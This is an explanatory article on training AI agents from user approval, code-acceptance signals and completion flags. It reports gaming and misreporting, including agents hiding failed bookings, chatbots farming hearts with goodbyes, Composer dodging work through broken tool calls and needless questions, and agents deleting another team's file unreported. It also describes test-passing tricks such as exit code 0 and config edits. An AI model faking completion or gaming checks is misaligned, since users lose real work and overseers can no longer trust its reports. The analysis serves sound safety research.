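They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tested a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

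In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. An honest assistant might ask the same question, so it becomes suspicious only when it repeatedly follows failed bookings, and a judge that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag it.

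Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, the scores did not differ at all, presumably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. The added safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the harm in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

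Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results all come from simulated users. The ratings in three of the four settings came from the same small model that was being trained, which may have quirks that people lack. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky choices unrealistic because the simulated users who made the harmful choice always enjoyed it. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training on up to ten was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse.

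They reply that the simulation needs to be right only about a small minority, since a model can learn to target them even if they are just 2% of users. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the minority supplies enough ratings to learn from. Ratings were plentiful in the simulation. On Meta's chatbot, a million messages would get about 1,000 hearts, and about 20 of those would come from 2% of users if they reacted as often as everyone else. Some of those 20 might come from people who reward bad behaviour on purpose. To learn the same targeting, a live system might need a lot of traffic, or a reward model that generalises from a few examples.

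### Hearts as a reward in a real product

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted heart. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3 in every version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
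|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave 28% more hearts, but that was a rise from only 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. The drop in the helpfulness score from 1.53 to 1.28 means that training the chatbot to earn more hearts made its answers worse in some of the ways expert raters valued. That score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so the drop can't be read as a 16% loss of usefulness.

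The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. In one example, it responded to a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, a user kept typing gibberish and the chatbot kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

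Han and colleagues found that their reward model, which was based on users' heart reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

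The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Bad influence also seems most likely in conversations on personal topics. *Who's in Charge?* examined a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

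Han and colleagues report nothing like the lies and targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Meta's chatbot had a weaker incentive, since two other rewards outweighed the hearts and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. But they looked for changes by reading examples and measuring how positive the replies sounded. They acknowledge that this approach can't catch finer changes, and it would probably have missed behaviour aimed at a few users.

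### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Research from 2026 suggests that human approval is one of several causes of sycophancy in general, though it seemed the obvious one after the GPT-4o episode.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. They separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, this margin was 8.6 percentage points overall but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in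 values, the margin was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 points when the user had made such a claim.

So the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what they are asked. Of these groups, the Arena voters most resemble the people who click thumbs up or down in a chatbot, and they favoured agreement most strongly in a kind of case where agreement can do harm.

A reward model trained on human choices can inherit this preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt in a set designed to invite agreement, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. An average over all the prompts can hide this, because the correcting answers scored higher on most of them.

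Other training goals can offset the preference, at least partly. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) that also rewarded honesty and harmlessness, using 360 prompts chosen to draw out answers that take over a user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the share of such answers much, even though users' raw thumbs ratings had favoured conversations of this kind.

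Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through the training of three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

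Studies may disagree partly because of how they measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count doesn't separate the force of the objection from how firmly the model held its answer, and that later training mostly changes the latter.

Yang and colleagues' result weakens the claim that human preferences created sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of live approval. They studied how three models were built before release, whereas an agent that learns on the job would keep collecting new ratings of its own behaviour. Their result also means such an agent starts out with sycophantic habits, which approval can then strengthen.

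Memory can increase sycophancy without any reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An agent that only keeps notes on its users could therefore become more sycophantic as the notes build up. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

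### When approval data is worth using

Users' approval still contains information that is hard to get elsewhere. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Even in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Approval was also associated with continued use in Meta's data. When the share of messages that earned a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and sociable users may simply give more hearts and return more often. Returning is also an imperfect sign of benefit, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined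 to return to the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a conflict.

The stronger evidence supports using approval to test a model rather than to train it. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score for each version and the change in hearts in live tests. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on facts, helpfulness and safety. This works best if the model hasn't been trained on the score, because after such training a high score may only mean that the model says goodbye more often.

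Written complaints are safer to learn from than ratings when they identify a fault, because someone can check "You booked the wrong date" against the record, whereas a bare thumbs-down gives no specific fault to check. Don-Yehiya et al. and Kleine Buening et al. used written complaints to improve models' answers.

Kongsilp's simulated shop shows that approval can work well as a reward when customers can see the result. After the polite goodbyes had ruined three agents, Kongsilp built a new reader that ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the outcome. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8% with the previous reader. Four of the five agents that used the new reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the score of 63 for agents trained on the true outcomes.

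The gains did not last. By day 60 those four agents had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of what they had learned from was still correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The stricter reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the agents trained on true outcomes, but that may not fully explain the decline. The skill was also very simple, since nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase at all.

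Kongsilp advises learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. For a booking agent, that could mean asking for a rating after the airline's confirmation arrives rather than right after the agent's message, though fewer people would probably answer.

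## What does a model learn when the reward is read from users' behaviour?

Users produce far more behavioural signals than ratings. A programmer accepts a suggestion or types over it, leaves an edit in the code or deletes it, and moves on to the next task or replies "no, not like that". The company training the model has to decide what each reaction means, and the model learns from that interpretation even if it is wrong.

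### Accept or ignore

Code completion is the simplest case. As a programmer types, the model suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method. It records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds and a rejection otherwise, so a good suggestion that takes eleven seconds to check is recorded as a rejection.

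Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain Cursor's reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants its completion model, Tab, to show a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

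0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make no suggestion otherwise. It doesn't need a separate filter to hide weak suggestions.

Tab seems to have learned mostly to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected. It made 21% fewer suggestions and their acceptance rate rose by 28%, so programmers accepted about as many as before for the same amount of typing (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That is useful because interruptions are distracting, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better.

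### What acceptance leaves out

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a code suggestion as the time it saves the programmer. That depends on how long the programmer would have taken to write the code alone, and how long it takes to check and repair the suggestion. Acceptance measures none of these times. A programmer might accept twenty lines and spend ten minutes fixing them, or reject a suggestion that contained a useful idea.

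Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing when the suggestion appears. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled each moment with their state of mind, such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. A reward based on acceptance therefore partly measures whether the suggestion arrived at a good moment.

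A more serious problem is that short suggestions are easier to accept. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five lines are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the programmer accepts only when everything shown is right, the whole suggestion earns 0.34 on average under the simplified Tab reward, while the first line alone earns 0.65. The model can then earn more reward by offering the remaining lines one at a time, which gives the programmer the same code but with five interruptions.

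Mozannar and colleagues found some evidence of this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptance using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, then gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the version the model rated most likely to be accepted ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems, and was a single token for at least 40. The bias didn't appear when the programmer had written only a description of the problem, and it may partly reflect the short suggestions that GitHub Copilot had shown the 535 programmers. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which could reduce the problem.

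### How Composer learns from live use

Composer, Cursor's agent model, reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project, so no single keypress can serve as its verdict. Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 how Cursor trains it on live use instead:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and distils the responses into rewards.
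3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for anything that has got significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays close to the behaviour of the model being trained. With data from an older checkpoint, training would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

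Each piece of live feedback is also a weak signal, with no parallel attempts for comparison, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from spring 2026, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that live training can't build a model from nothing, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. The model still learns mostly in simulated environments.

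Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, but he would not discuss the details of the training reward. Cursor has not published its reward function, and its account of Composer describes only parts of it. For example, some of the reward comes from the edits the model makes.

Cursor reports an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before users get a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and, for example, 80% of edits stayed before, about 82% stayed afterwards. Gains of this size can add up over many cycles, but the first two measures probably resemble the rewards used in training, as the thumbs ratings did in OpenAI's test of its sycophantic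 update.

### Kept edits and annoyed replies

An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody examined it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share them. Overall, 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved set of changes to the project. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where programmer and agent wrote it together.

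A reward for kept code would favour the vibe-coding sessions. But an automatic security scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Differences between the kinds of projects may explain some of that gap. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share of kept code could mean better-targeted work or less scrutiny.

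The company also has to decide whether an edit still counts as staying if someone renames a variable in it or moves the line to another file. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by following 854,139 lines of human and agent code after they were merged into 215 projects. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that code by the autonomous agent Devin was changed sooner than human code. Only three did after they allowed for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. When they compared code only within the same project, no analysis detected a difference.

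The same statistical problem could affect training. If a team drops a feature and deletes 5,000 lines, a system that records 5,000 negative verdicts has learned only one fact about one project. People also change code for reasons other than dissatisfaction. An earlier study that Rahman and colleagues describe found that people most often modify AI-written files to extend their features, which may be a sign that the code was worth building on.

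Code written by agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, and the choices affected the size of this result but hardly ever its direction. Measures of kept code can therefore be informative, but they are easy to misread when a company picks one definition and optimises for it.

To learn from annoyed follow-ups, a system must also guess which messages show dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could do this, using 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a response. The software was scored on both finding these messages and avoiding false alarms. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best methods reached about 33%. GPT-5.1, shown only the user's message, scored 26%.

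The software classified some users as dissatisfied when they had only moved on to another topic. Others were dissatisfied but wrote only a word, such as "SHORTER". Programmers' reactions may be easier to interpret, and Cursor has far more data. Still, a 3.13% fall in messages that a classifier labels as dissatisfied could mean that users are happier, that they express their annoyance differently, or that they have given up on the task.

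### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two hacks that got it a higher live reward for not doing the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

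In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the change.

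An illustrative reward shows why dodging is attractive. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and dodging the task earns 0. If the chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average:

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Dodging therefore earns more reward whenever p is below one half. On a task the model would complete 40% of the time, an attempt earns −0.2 on average, so a model that maximises this reward will dodge. Many users would prefer the attempt, since a 40% chance of finishing the job is worth having and they can undo a bad edit.

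The calculation has the same form as the one for Tab. Cursor chose a threshold for Tab and set the rewards so that, below it, making no suggestion scored higher than making one. Composer's threshold arose by accident, from a rule about which examples to discard and a reward for edits that included no penalty for failing to make one.

A discarded example doesn't directly encourage anything, because the training system makes no update from it. But when most attempts at a hard task fail, training makes those attempts less likely and whatever else the model might have done more likely. That includes the broken call, so the hack can spread without ever being rewarded.

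In the illustration, scoring a broken call at −1 solves the problem, because an attempt with any chance of success earns more than that on average. With the same penalty for questions, the model would learn to guess what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking, which would do harm. A milder penalty of 0.4 would make attempts worthwhile whenever p is above 0.3, but it would still penalise useful questions as much as evasive ones.

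One alternative is to base a question's reward on what happens next. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the average reward for the edit rises from −0.2 to +0.8, and the question should get credit for some of that gain. A question asked only to avoid the edit would bring no such gain. The company would have to link rewards across several messages, and questions that users never answer would have no score.

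Cursor also can't just aim for fewer questions, because coding agents may more often ask too few than too many. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half.

### Do users catch the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data, interprets it and calculates the reward. But they argue that a hack is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Cursor can therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

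This argument has some merit. Cassano says that Composer can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that it doesn't use in production. Live training removes that opportunity. Programmers also complain readily. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts.

But Cursor's two examples fit the argument poorly. Users could presumably see a broken tool call or a needless question, and some must have been annoyed, but that didn't stop either hack from spreading. Examples with broken tool calls never reached training, and the reward for edits outweighed any irritation at the questions. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring and doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues also write that raising a reward that truly captures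 what users want must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but a successful hack shows that the reward doesn't capture what users want.

The argument works better for hacks that get in a user's way immediately, such as code that won't run, than for gradual changes in the model's habits. If Composer asks one unnecessary question in every twenty requests, each programmer may see nothing wrong, and only someone with figures for thousands of users can see the trend. The problem then gets reported as a bug only if somebody has thought to chart how often Composer asks such questions.

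Reward read from users' behaviour is weakest for faults that look like success. A programmer may be satisfied with an edit that passes the tests but contains a security hole, and keep it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. An agent that learns from users' reactions could be rewarded for such claims if users believe them.

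Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users react to failures. They had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, and it found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were clearly visible from the user's side, and the rest were mixed. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would miss most of these failures.

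Those figures probably overstate the problem for coding agents. A programmer whose software crashes has more reason to come back than someone who got a wrong answer about history. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain about the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original prompts and found fewer failures, though most were still invisible. But nobody replied to these new answers, so the test is weak evidence of what today's users would notice.

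Even so, half is a large share, and training on users' reactions may make the remaining faults harder to find. Hacks tend to lose reward and disappear when users notice them, but can keep earning reward when users don't. After many cycles, a low rate of complaints might mean the model has become more reliable, or that its remaining faults are mostly ones users can't see.

### When the verdict comes hours later

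Cursor says that most interactions are still short enough for Composer to receive feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That fits Baumann and colleagues' finding that half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. But Cursor expects agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

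Judging finished work has advantages. A programmer who asked for a working payment page can try to make a payment, and the model earns no reward for splitting the job into small acceptable steps if the page doesn't work. The programmer also has less need to guess whether an early edit will be useful.

But it becomes harder to tell which decision led to the user's verdict. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, counted 761 million calls to language models in a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, or about 59 per session. User messages were sparse, and each set off a long run of calls. If a user rejects the result of 59 calls because of one bad decision, a simple reward also penalises the other 58. Cassano said this problem, known as credit assignment, gets harder as tasks get longer.

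Fewer verdicts also slow down learning. An agent that gets a reaction every five minutes collects 96 in an eight-hour day, while one that reports every four hours collects two. For this reason, Cassano expects that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen its training cycle, which it is now trying to shorten. A hack could then go on for longer before it showed up in the data. A programmer who returns to four hours of work also has far more to check, so an edit may survive only because they never opened that file.

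Directing feedback at the step that went wrong is a partial remedy. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it used written feedback on individual turns, much like the hints in OpenClaw-RL, to adjust the model's probabilities for those turns only. Cursor applied this method to behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates. The method avoids penalising good decisions made around a bad one, but a person or another model must first find the bad one.

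## What goes wrong when the reward is a sign that the task is finished?

A completion flag records that a task is done, for example that the tests pass or a ticket is closed. Software can turn the flag into a reward of 1 or 0 within seconds, whereas users' reactions are hard to interpret and come late on long tasks. But a person or program has to set the flag, and an agent trained on it learns to do whatever gets it set.

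### Who sets the flag?

The most trustworthy completion flags come from events outside the agent's control, such as a bank receiving a transfer, a courier scanning a parcel or an airline issuing a ticket number. The agent has to do something real to trigger these events, but it may do the wrong thing, such as buying a ticket with a valid number to the wrong city.

Other people set some flags, for example when a customer confirms that a fault is fixed or a manager signs off an expense claim. These flags have the same weakness as approval signals, because people can vouch only for what they can see.

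The agent itself sets some of the signs that a task is finished. A support agent may have permission to close its own tickets, and an agent that fills in forms may tick the box marked "identity checked". If the reward depends on such a sign, the agent can earn the reward without doing the work.

Some flags look independent of the agent but aren't. Programmers write the tests in a code repository and software runs them, yet a coding agent can often edit the same files. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models in a programming environment that they had deliberately left open to three tricks:

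- The model's code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- The program stops early with exit code 0. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and by convention 0 means that nothing went wrong.
- The model adds a configuration file that the testing software reads, and uses it to change the results.

In each case the flag is set to "passed" but the problem is unsolved. The confirmation page for a submitted form has a similar but milder fault, because it shows that the form arrived but not that anyone will accept it.

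### When does a support case count as resolved?

Customer support relies heavily on whether a case is marked resolved. Intercom, a large seller of support software, charges companies for each conversation its AI agent, Fin, resolves, so it has had to define "resolved." Replying to a customer, bosbeest, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom explains that it bills when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, either by clicking "Get more help" or by writing back with a follow-up request.

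A conversation therefore counts as resolved when the customer stops replying. A participant in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, another thread on Intercom's forum, says the customer must be silent for 24 hours after Fin's last message. According to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom takes the resolution off the bill if the customer later reopens the same conversation, even in another billing period. The poster wanted to know about customers who come back another way, such as by phone, and had found nobody discussing it.

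*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a feature request on Intercom's forum, calls a customer's silence an unsafe indicator that the problem was solved. It adds that even someone who confirms a fix may find out later that it didn't work. The forum now lists the request as released, so companies can presumably see how many customers return after the AI was assumed to have solved their problem.

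Intercom also uses stricter definitions. Its glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* requires the agent to carry out the necessary actions and confirm the result with the customer. Intercom has also changed its pricing to charge for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin successfully completes an action it was configured to perform. The workflow can include a human where one is needed, so handing a case over no longer has to count as a failure. But the new flag still records that an action was completed, which was also true when the agent gave store credit for a broken kettle.

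These rules are for billing and are not evidence that Intercom trains Fin on resolutions. We can only infer what an agent would learn if a company used the silence rule as its reward.

Such an agent would earn reward whenever a customer didn't write back, whether the problem was solved or the customer had given up. Suppose it gets 100 difficult cases, most of which it can't solve. If it passes them all to a person, it earns nothing. If it instead sends a help article that solves 10 cases, while 40 customers ask for a person and 50 give up, it scores 60. If 10 of those who gave up later reopen the chat, the score falls to 50, still five times the number of problems solved.

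The agent could raise its score further with small changes of wording, such as no longer mentioning that a person is available. It might also suggest a remedy that takes two days to show any effect, which would carry the conversation past the 24-hour limit, or recommend the telephone line, where a second complaint wouldn't reopen the chat. Each of these is sometimes reasonable, so a supervisor reading one conversation would have little reason to object. The agent wouldn't need to intend any of this, because training would only have to strengthen phrasings that happened to get no reply. Williams and colleagues' simulated booking agent learned in much the same way to hide failed bookings from users who disliked hearing about them.

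Reopened cases, like the complaint about the kettle on day nine, would also come too late for an agent that trains every night.

### When faking earns more than working

Suppose an agent receives 1 if the task is flagged as finished and 0 if it isn't. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average. The agent can always fake a finished task, and the check catches half of the fakes, so an agent that only fakes earns more, 0.5 on average.

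More generally, if honest work succeeds with probability p and the check catches a share c of fakes, honest work earns more only when:

p > 1 − c

If the agent completes a task 40% of the time (p = 0.4), the check has to catch more than 60% of fakes. If it completes the task only 10% of the time, the check has to catch more than 90%. The hardest tasks therefore need the best checks, but often nobody has a good check for them.

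An agent can do better than either by working honestly and faking only when the work fails. It then earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

| What the agent does | Tasks really done | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and admits failure | 40% | 0.4 |
| Always fakes | 0% | 0.5 |
| Works honestly and fakes after failing | 40% | 0.7 |

The case in the last row would be the hardest for a company to notice. The company's reports would show completion rising from 40% to 70% with no change in the work done, and 30 of every 70 tasks reported as finished would be fake. A customer who examined a few at random would find most of them fine.

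A better check would reduce this incentive but not remove it. Once the work has failed, admitting it earns 0, while faking success earns more than 0 on average as long as the check misses some fakes. To remove the incentive, the company has to penalise the fakes it catches. If a caught fake earns −1 and the check catches half of them, faking after a failure earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as admitting it. With any better check, faking earns less than 0. But the company then has to distinguish fakes from honest failures, and a failed test looks the same in both cases. Penalising every failure would teach the agent to avoid hard tasks, as Composer did.

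The agent can learn to fake without working any of this out. Suppose it starts by working honestly nine times in ten and faking once. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. Under GRPO, fakes would get an average credit of +0.09 and honest attempts −0.01. Each update makes fakes a little more common, as long as the check stays the same and fakes earn more.

### How often do agents cheat today?

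The calculation assumes that the agent sometimes fakes to begin with. Current agents do, though some much less than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

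| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private ones to AI developers.

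Gray Swan defines cheating in its tests as more than faking completion. It also includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This did free up space, so a completion flag based on free space would have recorded a success.

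Tasks that can't be completed honestly give a cleaner measure of faking, because any pass must be a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two existing coding benchmarks. In one version, a changed test contradicts the task's written description, and in the other, the tests contradict each other. An honest agent would report the problem. Each model gets either a bare setup without tools or a fuller one with several, which shows whether more freedom to act leads to more cheating.

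Anthropic uses impossible tasks in its own testing. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nothing about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Nothing about hacking | 24.0% | 13.3% |
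| Using a computer through its screen | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded more to the instruction not to hack. That instruction didn't reduce Opus 4.6's cheating on the computer-use tasks. Its cheating rate appeared to rise, but that may be noise. These rates are far above the lowest ones in Gray Swan's table, partly because an agent given an impossible task can only cheat or admit defeat. An agent at work will meet both possible and impossible tasks, including tickets that nobody could resolve.

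The wording of the goal also affects whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent cheat. Rewarding agents for a completion flag teaches them something close to that instruction.

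Some behavior measured as cheating may come from a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine that it found on the computer and didn't mention this in its final report. When Hoang added a definition saying that the test concerned the model's own thinking, the model didn't use the engine in any of five new games and lost all five. Five games is a small sample, but an agent that uses every available tool isn't obviously cheating if nobody has said which tools are off limits, although the failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

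Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace a good check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters, known as a flag. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the tests covered five models, with 475 runs each. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

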